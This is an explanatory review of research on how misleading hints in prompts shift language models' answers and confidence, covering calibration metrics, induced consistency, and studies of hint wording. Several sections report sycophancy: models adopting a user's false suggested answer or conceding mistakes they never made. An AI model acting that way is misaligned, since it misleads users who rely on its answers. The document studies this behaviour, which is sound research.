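# How misleading hints change a language model's confidence and its calibration

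## What is a model's confidence, and how can a hint disturb it?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. A confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. If the score is reliable, users can accept the high-scoring answers and have a person check the rest.

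Misleading hints are one way to test that reliability. A misleading hint is a statement in the prompt (the text the model receives) that names or supports a wrong answer, called the planted answer. If C is wrong, examples include "I think the answer is C" and "Wikipedia claims that the answer is C". Researchers ask a model the same question without the hint (the clean prompt) and with it (the hinted prompt), then compare the answers and the confidence. Since the correct answer is the same in both cases, the comparison helps show whether confidence follows correctness or the content of the prompt.

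### Three measures of confidence

Suppose a model is asked "Which planet has the shortest day?", with the options A (Earth), B (Mars), C (Saturn) and D (Jupiter), and it answers D. This is correct, because Jupiter turns once in just under ten hours and Saturn takes about forty minutes longer.

The simplest measure is stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence. The prompt asks for an answer and a probability, and the model writes, say, "D, 85%". This takes one call and needs only the output text, so it works on commercial models that outsiders can reach only through a provider's interface. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to compare 15 such models in *ConfidenceBench*. They concede that the 85% is generated text like any other and may partly reflect how the request is framed. A related measure, P(True), uses a separate call to ask the model how likely a fixed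 answer is to be true.

Consistency-based confidence requires no number from the model. A researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts. If seven of ten answers are D, two are C and one is B, the confidence in D is 0.7. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, write this as

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

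where $\tilde{Y}$ is the answer under examination, $\hat{Y}_i$ is the answer on repeat $i$, and the indicator equals 1 when the two match. Text access is enough here too, but the cost grows in proportion to the number of repeats, and free-text answers need a rule for deciding when two of them mean the same thing. If each repeat carries a different misleading hint, the result is induced consistency.

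Token probability is taken from the model's output distribution. If the answer is "D", it is the probability of the token "D" at the point where the answer begins, perhaps 0.78. It takes almost no extra computation, but many commercial providers do not expose these probabilities. Longer answers also require combining the probabilities of several tokens. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean so that an answer does not score lower just because it is long. Token probability can also be high for a false claim. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which each word follows naturally from the one before. In their comparison on GPT-3, token probabilities performed only modestly better than stated confidence.

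### Calibration and its scores

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. One sorts $n$ answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size $n_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

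The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ in each answer and its correctness $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. A forecaster who assigns 50% confidence to every answer has a Brier score of 0.25 regardless of how many are correct. One who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% each time has an expected score of 0.1875.

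AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5.

Now suppose a model answers ten questions, reports 90% each time and gets seven right. All ten answers fall into one bin, so ECE is |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.20. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. Each right answer adds 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.81, which makes the Brier score (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. Then a misleading hint goes into every prompt. Three of the right answers turn wrong, and the model still reports 90% throughout. ECE rises to 0.50 and the Brier score to 0.49, while AUROC stays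 at 0.5 because there was no ranking to lose. The confidence itself has not moved at all; both scores got worse because accuracy fell. (ECE can also improve under false hints, if an overconfident model loses more confidence than accuracy.)

One score is not enough to judge a model's confidence. When Xiong and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to reason step by step, it solved 93.6% of a set of school arithmetic problems and gave 100% confidence for every answer. Its ECE was a low 0.064, but its confidence couldn't help identify the errors because it was the same for every answer. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. A model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its average estimate was 0.617, but it settled only nine, or 0.103. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than it would have got by putting 50%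 on every conjecture. Its AUROC was still 0.714, so the estimates were useful for deciding which conjectures to try first, even though they were poor as probabilities. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC together with ECE and Brier for this kind of reason.

Good values on all of these scores can still mislead. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated an estimator that is given each question's difficulty and ignores the answer. It reached an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. It would assign the same confidence to Jupiter as to Saturn, so its confidence would not change if a hint replaced one answer with the other.

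### What a hint can change

The probability of "D" is always a probability given the text that comes before it, and a hint is part of that text. This is true of each repeated answer as well, and of the digits in a stated percentage. A hint can therefore change the answer, the confidence in it, or both. Adoption means that the model gives the planted answer where it gave another answer to the clean prompt. If the clean answer was D and the hint names C, there are six main cases:

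| | Confidence falls | Confidence is unchanged | Confidence rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model keeps D | The hint casts doubt on a right answer | The hint has no visible effect | The false claim for C goes with more confidence in D |
| Model adopts C | The wrong answer comes with some warning | The wrong answer looks as safe as the right one did | The wrong answer looks safer than the right one did |

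If a model adopts the hinted answer and its confidence stays the same, a researcher who compares only average confidence with and without hints will record no effect, even though the hint may have shifted the model's probabilities a lot. Suppose the model gives D 85% on the clean prompt and C 85% on the hinted one. If the probabilities of the four options sum to one, C had at most 15% before the hint, so its implied probability rose by at least 70 percentage points.

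Other outcomes need separate counts. A model may switch from D to B, which nobody suggested. Its clean answer may also have been C already, in which case the hint can raise confidence in an error but cannot cause adoption. Adoption alone does not identify a cause. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, and suggestibility is its tendency to give credence to a claim because it was presented with it. A hint that begins "I think" could cause adoption through either.

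### Confidence without hints

To measure how a hint changes a model's confidence, we need to know how that confidence behaves without a hint. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues tested five models on eight datasets and found that stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, a pattern they compare to how people talk about certainty. GPT-3 had an average ECE of 0.52 and an average AUROC of 0.51, which is barely better than chance. GPT-4, the best of the five, had averages of 0.18 and 0.63. For GPT-3.5, using the agreement among five answers instead of a single stated value raised average AUROC from 0.56 to 0.73.

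Models tested in 2026 differ much more from one another. On the 200 multiple-choice questions of ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had Brier scores of 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.367. Five of the fifteen models did worse than the blind guesser's 0.1875. Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence values and was correct more often when it stated higher ones, whereas nearly all of Flash-Lite's values were near 25% or above 80%. Round numbers are still common, but less so than before. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 91.4% of stated values from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

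Overconfidence also depends heavily on the questions. The same paper found that it grew as questions got harder. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions from many languages and cultures, found that most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. A model that does well on familiar trivia can be badly overconfident elsewhere.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of measures that need little compute in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 100 questions from TriviaQA, a set of short-answer quiz questions. Each model first returned an answer and a confidence together. A second call asked for P(True) with the answer fixed, and three more calls asked the question again from scratch. The agreement score is the share of those three answers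 that matched the original. The team then checked every apparent error by hand, accepted seven right answers that the automatic marking had rejected, and dropped one question whose answer was disputed (the origin of French fries). On the remaining 99 questions, DeepSeek made nine errors and Sonnet made eight.

| Model | Measure | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated with the answer | 0.0422 | 0.0286 | 0.956 |
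| DeepSeek Flash | P(True) | 0.1321 | 0.1333 | 0.920 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Agreement of three answers | 0.0572 | 0.0640 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated with the answer | 0.0491 | 0.0477 | 0.937 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | P(True) | 0.0611 | 0.0745 | 0.959 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement of three answers | 0.1481 | 0.1440 | 0.790 |

Stated confidence did far better here than in 2023, and agreement had the lowest AUROC for both models. P(True) was the best measure for ranking Sonnet's answers, but it was much too low for DeepSeek, averaging 0.776 when accuracy was 0.909. Averaging stated confidence with agreement raised DeepSeek's AUROC and lowered Sonnet's, but neither change was statistically reliable. Meyer and colleagues stress that the sample is small. DeepSeek made only nine errors, so each one accounts for a ninth of its AUROC. The questions were also fairly easy for these models. In a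 side test on 100 biographical claims, confidence averaged 0.919 for claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.830 for those it contradicted, but it contradicted only five.

A model's repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. All three additional answers agreed with four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. One of these errors was a wrong account of where the ambulance originated, and sampling again changed the wording but not the misconception. Three repeats are few, but more repeats do not remove the problem. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs with 50 answers per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers from GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) summarises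 results from Tan and colleagues (2025), who isolated errors on which all fifteen samples agreed. A measure of how far the sampled answers differ in meaning detected those errors with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. When a hint puts the same false claim in every repeat of a question, the answers may agree because of that claim.

### The noise from neutral rewording

Confidence also moves when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter. Meyer and colleagues kept all 99 answers fixed and asked for P(True) again in two equivalent forms. They asked for the probability of being correct on a scale from 0 to 100, and separately for the probability of being incorrect, which they subtracted from one. The average score moved by 0.043 to 0.084, depending on the model and the wording. Between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, so software that accepts answers above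 that threshold would have treated four to nine answers differently because of phrasing alone. Some of Sonnet's crossings may be ordinary randomness, since the researchers could not set its sampling temperature and do not report repeating the identical request.

Other tests suggest that confidence is more stable, partly because they measure something different. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two wordings of the confidence request on 100 questions with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the scores. But scores can correlate that strongly even if one wording raises them overall, which could change which answers pass a fixed threshold. Xia and colleagues reworded the instruction to answer. When the answer kept its meaning, stated confidence had an average standard deviation of only about 0.01 to 0.02 on two of their datasets.

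Consistency-based confidence depends on how the question is worded. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected six answers from GPT-3.5 to each TriviaQA question, either all to one wording or one to each of six paraphrases. When they measured uncertainty by how widely the answers spread, AUROC rose from 0.79 with one wording to 0.85 with the paraphrases, so the spread under a single wording had missed some of the model's uncertainty.

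Token probability can change the most. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed in five small open models and changed only the text before it. Mean token confidence rose from 0.149 with the bare question to 0.732 with the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Even remarks with no bearing on the answer can affect confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that short critical, approving or irrelevant cues before the question raised stated confidence in three small open models.

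A hint experiment therefore needs neutral rewordings as a control, preferably on the same model and with the same measure. If a false hint moved 6% of fixed answers across the 0.8 line, the change would be within the range Meyer and colleagues got from rephrasing the request. A consistent shift towards the planted answer would be harder to attribute to wording, since neutral paraphrases don't point to C.

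## How can misleading hints be used to measure confidence?

Researchers usually use misleading hints to test confidence measures, but the hints can also be used to measure confidence. Xiong and colleagues proposed a method called induced consistency, which gives a model several misleading hints and treats the share that fail to change its answer as the confidence in that answer.

When somebody suggests a different answer, people who are sure of their own are usually less likely to waver than people who are guessing. Xiong and colleagues argue that a model should behave similarly, so the harder it is to change its answer, the more confident it should be. They also thought that asking in different ways might produce more variation than repeating the same prompt.

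### The procedure

The model first answers the clean prompt, reasoning step by step. The procedure will score this original answer. Xiong and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to zero. The model then takes the most probable token at each step, so repeating the same prompt should give nearly the same output.

The researcher then picks a wrong answer at random and inserts it into one of twelve templates, such as "My teacher tells me the answer is" or "I vaguely remember the answer is". The model answers the question again with this hint in the prompt, still at temperature zero. The researcher repeats this with new hints, collecting five answers per question in the main comparison, and counts how many match the original answer.

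The hinted prompts also include a disclaimer that the hint is only for reference and that the model's stated confidence should describe its own answer, not the accuracy of the hint. This makes the test milder than a false claim in an ordinary conversation, where nobody adds such a warning.

Choosing a wrong answer to plant requires an answer key, which a researcher may have but a user who needs a confidence score does not. The user can only plant an option that differs from the model's original answer. Suppose the right answer is A and the model has answered B. A researcher who picks among the wrong options will plant B, C or D, so one hint in three supports the model's error and may make the model more likely to keep it. A user who avoids the model's answer will plant A, C or D, so one hint in three is correct, and if the model switches to it, the confidence score for B falls, as it should.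 The user's rule should therefore separate right from wrong answers somewhat better than the researcher's.

### Two ways to score the answers

The plain score is the usual agreement share, with the $M$ hinted answers $\hat{Y}_i$ as the repeats and the original answer $\tilde{Y}$ as the one under examination. With five answers it can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Xiong and colleagues therefore also tried Avg-Conf, which weights each answer by the confidence $C_i$ that the model states with it:

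$$C_{\text{conf}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i=\tilde{Y}\}\,C_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}C_i}$$

Suppose the original answer is B and the five hinted prompts produce B, B, B, C and B, with stated confidence of 90%, 85%, 80%, 70% and 90%. Four of the five answers match the original, so the plain score is 0.80. Avg-Conf is (90 + 85 + 80 + 90) / 415 = 345/415, or 0.83. This is slightly higher than the plain score because the model was least confident when it switched to C. If it had given C with 100% confidence, Avg-Conf would be 345/445, or 0.78.

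Avg-Conf uses only the relative sizes of the stated values, so five B answers at 40% each would score 1, as would five at 95%. An earlier version of the paper had a hybrid score that avoids this. A hinted answer that agrees with the original contributes the average of the two stated confidences, and one that disagrees contributes 1 minus its own stated confidence. The score is the mean of these contributions. If the original answer was B at 90%, the five contributions in the example are 0.90, 0.875, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.90, and the score is 0.765.

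The difference matters in the case that Xiong and colleagues used to motivate the combination. A model gives a wrong answer with 100% confidence and keeps that answer through every repeat, but its stated confidence drops. Plain agreement and Avg-Conf are both 1, so only the hybrid score reflects the drop.

A 2023 method by Chen and Mueller, cited in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025), also combines agreement across samples with the model's own estimate of its confidence.

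### What must hold for the premise to apply to a model

A simplified picture shows what the method measures. Suppose that, on the clean prompt, the model gives its original answer probability $p$ and the planted answer probability $q$, and that a hint multiplies the odds of the planted answer against the original by a factor $h$. At temperature zero the model adopts the planted answer when

$$h > \frac{p}{q}$$

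If $p$ is 0.60 and $q$ is 0.30, a hint that more than doubles the odds is enough. If $p$ is 0.95 and $q$ is 0.01, the hint must multiply them by more than 95. Induced consistency is then the share of hints too weak to overcome the model's preference for its original answer. (Step-by-step reasoning complicates this, because a hint can change the reasoning itself and with it both probabilities.)

For that share to measure confidence, $h$ has to be roughly the same from one question to the next. Otherwise a model that knows two subjects equally well might keep its answer on one and drop its answer on the other because it responds differently to the hint. Sycophancy is the obvious threat to this measure. *Unlocking the Power of LLM Uncertainty* (2024) notes, citing earlier work, that models often admit to mistakes they haven't made when a user questions them. A person can also give in out of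 politeness while still being sure, and an observer who sees only the new answer can't tell this from doubt.

The hints must also be suitably strong, because the model will keep every answer if they are too weak, giving each a score of 1, and abandon every answer if they are too strong, giving each a score of 0. Between these extremes the score can rank answers, but its level depends on the hints. A model that keeps an answer under 80% of one set of hints might keep it under only 50% of a more persuasive set, so there is no reason to expect a score of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance of being right. AUROC is therefore a fairer test of the premise than ECE, which a researcher can change by making the hints more or less persuasive.

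Choosing the planted answer at random adds noise. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.55, C 0.43, and A and D 0.01 each. It is nearly split between B and C, but a hint for A must multiply the odds of A against B by more than 55 to change the model's answer to A. If the random draw produces only A and D, the model will probably look certain of B. Planting the model's second choice, here C, would be a harder test.

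Finally, even a perfect measure of the model's preference would detect errors only if that preference is weaker for wrong answers than for right ones. If the model has learned a misconception well, the wrong answer can have a high $p/q$, and the model can keep giving it whatever the hint.

### Results on GPT-3.5

Xiong and colleagues compared induced consistency with two other ways of getting five answers from GPT-3.5. Plain resampling repeats the same prompt at a temperature of 0.7, and paraphrasing rewords the question each time. The baseline is a single step-by-step answer with a stated confidence. The table gives averages over five datasets, and its last two rows use the hybrid score from the earlier version of the paper.

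| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer, stated confidence | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| Paraphrasing, agreement | 0.243 | 0.692 |
| Plain resampling, agreement | 0.187 | 0.730 |
| Misleading hints, agreement | 0.173 | 0.696 |
| Plain resampling, hybrid score | 0.148 | 0.745 |
| Misleading hints, hybrid score | 0.142 | 0.702 |

Resistance to hints helps predict whether an answer is correct, with an AUROC of 0.696 compared with 0.564 for a single stated confidence. But resampling ranked the answers even better, without using any false claims. Hints did better than resampling only on ECE, by 0.014.

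Top-K prompting did almost as well with a single call, in which the model gives several guesses and a probability for each. Its average AUROC was 0.659, less than four points below that of the five hinted answers. The comparison is imperfect because the Top-K prompt left out the step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-3.5 then solved far fewer of the arithmetic problems (22.8% compared with 80.3%).

Adding stated confidence to the hinted answers reduced ECE from 0.173 to 0.142 but raised AUROC by only 0.006, so it improved the level of the scores much more than their ranking. AUROC rose from 0.615 to 0.656 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, but fell from 0.673 to 0.638 on questions about dates. In the conference version, Xiong and colleagues conclude that methods such as Avg-Conf generally beat plain agreement, especially when only a few answers can be sampled.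 They attribute this to the plain agreement score having only a few possible values.

### Law, arithmetic and a repeat on LLaMA 3

The averages hide large differences between subjects. *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a compressed 4-bit version of Meta's open model LLaMA 3, with 70 billion parameters. Its GPT-3.5 figures for hints and resampling are the same as those of Xiong and colleagues, so only the LLaMA results add new evidence. Each cell below gives ECE, then AUROC, both based on plain agreement among five answers.

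| Dataset | GPT-3.5, resampling | GPT-3.5, hints | LLaMA 3, resampling | LLaMA 3, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.063 / 0.927 | 0.080 / 0.886 | 0.022 / 0.793 | 0.044 / 0.838 |
| Date Understanding | 0.170 / 0.668 | 0.205 / 0.673 | 0.072 / 0.668 | 0.184 / 0.678 |
| StrategyQA | 0.233 / 0.608 | 0.218 / 0.615 | 0.173 / 0.601 | 0.117 / 0.653 |
| Professional Law | 0.260 / 0.656 | 0.183 / 0.593 | 0.271 / 0.646 | 0.189 / 0.597 |
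| Business Ethics | 0.207 / 0.790 | 0.178 / 0.713 | 0.159 / 0.553 | 0.140 / 0.750 |
| Average | 0.187 / 0.730 | 0.173 / 0.696 | 0.139 / 0.652 | 0.135 / 0.703 |

On law, hints reduced ECE by about 0.08 in both models but also made the ranking worse. A general fall in agreement would explain this. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 answered 51.7% of the law questions correctly. If its repeated answers agreed 78% of the time on average, confidence would exceed accuracy by about 0.26. If hints cut agreement to 70% for right and wrong answers alike, the gap would shrink to about 0.18, but errors would be no easier to find. The law questions also account for the whole ECE advantage of hints. Without them, average ECE is higher for hints than for resampling on both GPT-3.5 (0.170 versus 0.168) and LLaMA 3 (0.121 versus 0.107).

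Both methods worked best on arithmetic for both models. Correct calculations all end in the same number, but wrong ones can end in many different numbers, so agreement between answers is a good sign that they are correct. A model can also easily reject a wrong number planted in a hint once it has worked through the problem. Law questions offer four options and can't be settled by calculation. A model that has learned a legal rule incorrectly may choose the same wrong option every time, and one that has learned it only imprecisely may give up a right answer when a hint contradicts it.

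The ranking of the two methods reversed on LLaMA 3, where hints had an average AUROC of 0.703 and resampling had 0.652. Most of this lead comes from Business Ethics, where hints scored 0.750 and resampling 0.553. Without that dataset, the averages are 0.692 and 0.677. Business Ethics has only about 100 questions. GPT-3.5 got 61 right and 39 wrong, and with that split an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.05, which makes resampling's eight-point lead on GPT-3.5 doubtful. The 20-point gap on LLaMA 3 is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from a single small dataset.

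### How many hints are enough?

Xiong and colleagues also varied the number of hinted answers up to twelve, drawing five random selections for each number. With more hints, AUROC rose and varied less between selections. ECE kept improving on StrategyQA, but on Business Ethics it was generally best with around four hints.

Sampling error explains at least part of the gain in AUROC. If an answer would survive 80% of all possible hints, the standard error of its score from five independent hints is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/5}$, or 0.18, so an answer that would survive 60% can easily score as high. With twelve hints, the standard error is still 0.12.

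For Business Ethics, Xiong and colleagues suggest that further hints added little because there were only a few different answers for the hints to suggest. This can't be the full explanation, since more hints did help on StrategyQA, which has only two possible answers. The gap between the average agreement and the model's accuracy on each dataset may also matter, and more hints would not correct it.

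### Why the authors recommended plain resampling

Xiong and colleagues recommended that practitioners use plain resampling rather than hints or paraphrases, because they considered the differences in performance small and resampling simpler and more common. Hints need one call per answer, just as resampling does. They also require a set of templates and a rule for choosing the planted answers, and the type of claim used can affect the result.

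A model's resistance to misleading hints carries some information about whether its answer is correct, but these results do not show that it carries more than the ordinary variation between samples. If it did, hints should have ranked answers clearly and consistently better than repeated sampling. They did not on GPT-3.5, and on LLaMA 3 their lead came mostly from one dataset.

It is also unclear how much of that information depends on the hints being misleading, because the comparison had no condition in which an irrelevant sentence replaced the hint. Any new line in the prompt can change a chain of reasoning and, with it, a weakly supported answer. Induced consistency also counts every change from the original answer equally. If the original answer was B and the hint named C, a switch to D lowers the score as much as a switch to C. The score therefore mixes general instability with susceptibility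 to the hint's claim.

Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and the alternatives have improved since. On GPT-3.5, any method based on several answers easily beat a single stated confidence, but in the 2026 tests by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence beat agreement between answers. A hint-based score would now have to beat a much stronger single-call baseline, while using several times as many calls.

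### Variations without a false claim

Zhou and colleagues included hints mainly as a baseline for their own method, SteerConf, which also changes the prompt between answers but doesn't plant one. It asks the question five times, with instructions that range from "very cautious" to "very confident", and records an answer and a stated confidence each time. Its score is

$$c = \mu \cdot \kappa_{\text{ans}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}$$

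where $\mu$ is the mean stated confidence, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$ is the share of the most common answer. Confidence that shifts with the instructions lowers the score, and so does disagreement between the answers. With the five answers from the earlier example, $\mu$ is 0.83, $\sigma$ is 0.075 and $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$ is 0.8, which gives a score of 0.61.

On the same five datasets, SteerConf had an average ECE of 0.117 and an AUROC of 0.754 on GPT-3.5, and 0.075 and 0.745 on LLaMA 3. These results are much better than those for hints or resampling, but those baselines used only agreement between answers, while SteerConf also used stated confidence. The hybrid score with plain resampling, which uses the same information as SteerConf, had an AUROC of 0.745 on GPT-3.5, so most of SteerConf's advantage in ranking disappears there. Its advantage in ECE is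 larger. SteerConf also uses its score to choose which of the five answers to return, so it may not be scoring quite the same answers as the baselines.

Another option is to vary the question while preserving what it asks. Feng, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, note that a model can confidently give a wrong answer to a question yet answer correctly when a variation of the question requires the same knowledge. Repeating the original wording would miss this. Cox and colleagues found that paraphrases improved the ranking of GPT-3.5's answers, but Xiong and colleagues found that paraphrases did worse than resampling on the same model family. The two teams used different datasets and scored disagreement differently, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

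Cox and colleagues also split a model's uncertainty into a part that arises within one wording and a part that arises between wordings. The same split shows how hints and resampling differ. Let $A$ be 1 when an answer agrees with the original and 0 when it does not, and let $H$ be the hint in the prompt. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \mathbb{E}_H[\mathrm{Var}(A \mid H)] + \mathrm{Var}_H(\mathbb{E}[A \mid H])$$

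The first term is the variation between repeated answers under the same hint, and the second is the variation from one hint to another. Suppose a model keeps its answer 90% of the time under each of two hints and 30% of the time under a third. The total variance is 0.21, of which 0.13 arises within hints and 0.08 between them. Plain resampling uses a single prompt, so it can detect only the first kind of variation. Induced consistency at temperature zero removes nearly all of the first kind and leaves the second. Measuring both requires asking several times under each hint, with the temperature above zero. Cox and colleagues tried such mixed designs with paraphrases, for example by dividing six calls into three wordings with two answers each.

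Averaging over paraphrases of a question gives a better estimate of how the model answers it, because the paraphrases all have the same meaning. Misleading hints lack this advantage because each one adds a claim that was not in the question. Averaging over hints instead estimates how often the model keeps its answer when given those particular claims.

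## Does a firmer claim or a cited source move the model more?

How often a misleading hint changes a model's answer depends partly on the hint's wording. "I vaguely remember the answer is C" and "The textbook shows that answer is C" name the same wrong option, but most people would give the textbook more weight. Researchers have varied both how sure the speaker claims to be and what source the speaker cites. They have mostly measured how often models adopt the hinted answer or how much accuracy drops, so there is more evidence about how wording affects answers than about how it affects confidence.

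### Twelve wordings in three groups

Xiong and colleagues sorted the twelve templates of their induced-consistency method into three groups:

| Weak claim | Strong claim | External source |
|---|---|---|
| "I think the answer should be" | "I am 80% sure the answer is" | "My teacher tells me the answer is" |
| "I read online the answer is" | "I am pretty sure the answer is" | "The textbook shows that answer is" |
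| "I vaguely remember the answer is" | "Undoubtedly the answer is" | "An expert says that the answer is" |
| | "With my 100% confidence the answer is" | "Latest research shows that the answer is" |
| | | "Wikipedia claims that the answer is" |

Some of these placements are debatable. "I read online" cites a vague source but counts as a weak claim. "I am 80% sure" leaves a one-in-five chance of error, yet it is in the strong group with "Undoubtedly". The groups therefore only roughly separate firm or authoritative claims from weak ones.

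The comparison used GPT-3.5 and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. For each group, the table gives scores for plain agreement and for a version that also uses the model's stated confidence.

| Hint group | ECE, agreement | AUROC, agreement | ECE, with stated confidence | AUROC, with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak claim | 0.197 | 0.620 | 0.198 | 0.654 |
| Strong claim | 0.195 | 0.614 | 0.195 | 0.646 |
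| External source | 0.182 | 0.608 | 0.182 | 0.634 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that weak claims work best. Weak claims did have the best AUROC, but the order is reversed for ECE, where external sources had the lowest error and weak claims the highest. Their table nevertheless prints the weak group's ECE in bold as the best value. Xiong and colleagues suggest that even a weak hint makes the model reassess its answer, whereas a confident or well-sourced falsehood can make it abandon a correct answer that it held with moderate confidence.

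The yes-or-no format could produce both orders at once. If every hint names the only wrong answer, it opposes the model's original answer when that answer was right and supports it when it was wrong, so more persuasive hints make the ranking worse. Average agreement can still fall, because about 68% of GPT-3.5's answers to these questions were right, and the hints would oppose all of those.

Suppose the model keeps a right answer after 90% of weak hints and a wrong answer after 82%. Average agreement is then 0.874, which is 0.194 above accuracy. If stronger hints change these rates to 87% and 84%, average agreement falls to 0.860 and the gap to 0.180. ECE improves, although the scores separate right answers from wrong ones less well. On this reading, external sources moved GPT-3.5 the most and weak claims the least.

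The differences are too small to support much of a conclusion, though. In the same paper's main experiment, hints from the whole set of templates gave an ECE of 0.218 on StrategyQA, higher than any of the three groups alone. Something other than the wording must have changed ECE by at least 0.021, more than the 0.015 difference between the best and worst groups. For AUROC, even 2,000 questions would leave a standard error of about 0.013 on each value, although comparing groups on the same questions reduces the error of the difference. Xiong and colleagues also don't report how often each group changed an answer, so their results don't directly measure which wording is most persuasive.

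### "20% sure" and "80% sure"

Researchers have studied certainty expressions in prompts since at least 2023, when Kaitlyn Zhou, Dan Jurafsky and Tatsunori Hashimoto published *Navigating the Grey Area*. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) stated the user's certainty as a number. Their simulated user suggests an answer and asks for the model's thoughts. The user adds "I am about 20% sure I am correct" in some prompts, says 80% instead in others, and states no certainty in the rest. Each version appears once with the right answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong one.

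The team used 800 conversation forecasting questions and 3,900 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, which consists largely of reasoning problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of subject questions with up to ten options. In conversation forecasting, the model reads the first part of a real conversation and predicts how it ends, for example whether both sides of a negotiation will be satisfied. The table shows accuracy in percent when every suggestion is false.

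| Task | Model | No suggestion | No stated certainty | "20% sure" | "80% sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 61.9 | 16.6 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Forecasting | Mistral 7B | 50.6 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| Forecasting | Mixtral 8x22B | 57.6 | 19.1 | 22.3 | 21.3 |
| Forecasting | Qwen2 72B | 55.3 | 34.3 | 37.9 | 35.1 |
| Question answering | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 58.2 | 41.8 | 42.9 | 40.4 |
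| Question answering | Mixtral 8x22B | 55.0 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 46.3 |
| Question answering | Gemma 2 9B | 59.2 | 39.4 | 41.7 | 38.9 |

The models responded mainly to the answer the user suggested and hardly at all to how certain the user claimed to be. A false suggestion with no stated certainty cut accuracy by 21 to 45 percentage points in forecasting and by 7 to 20 in question answering. Lowering the user's stated certainty from 80% to 20% recovered at most 2.8 points, and Mistral 7B did very slightly worse at 20%. This is odd for a forecast with only two outcomes, because a user who is 20% sure of "yes" is in effect predicting "no".

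The small effect of hedging is probably real in question answering, where all three models did 2.0 to 2.8 points better with the hedged suggestion. Forecasting had fewer questions, so differences of one or two points there are within ordinary sampling error. Including a percentage in the suggestion also had no consistent effect in forecasting. LLaMA and Mistral lost more accuracy when the user gave either percentage than when the user gave none, while Mixtral and Qwen2 lost less, even at 80%. Sicilia and colleagues see the larger models' results as a promising sign that users can reduce sycophancy by hedging, but add that considerable bias remains.

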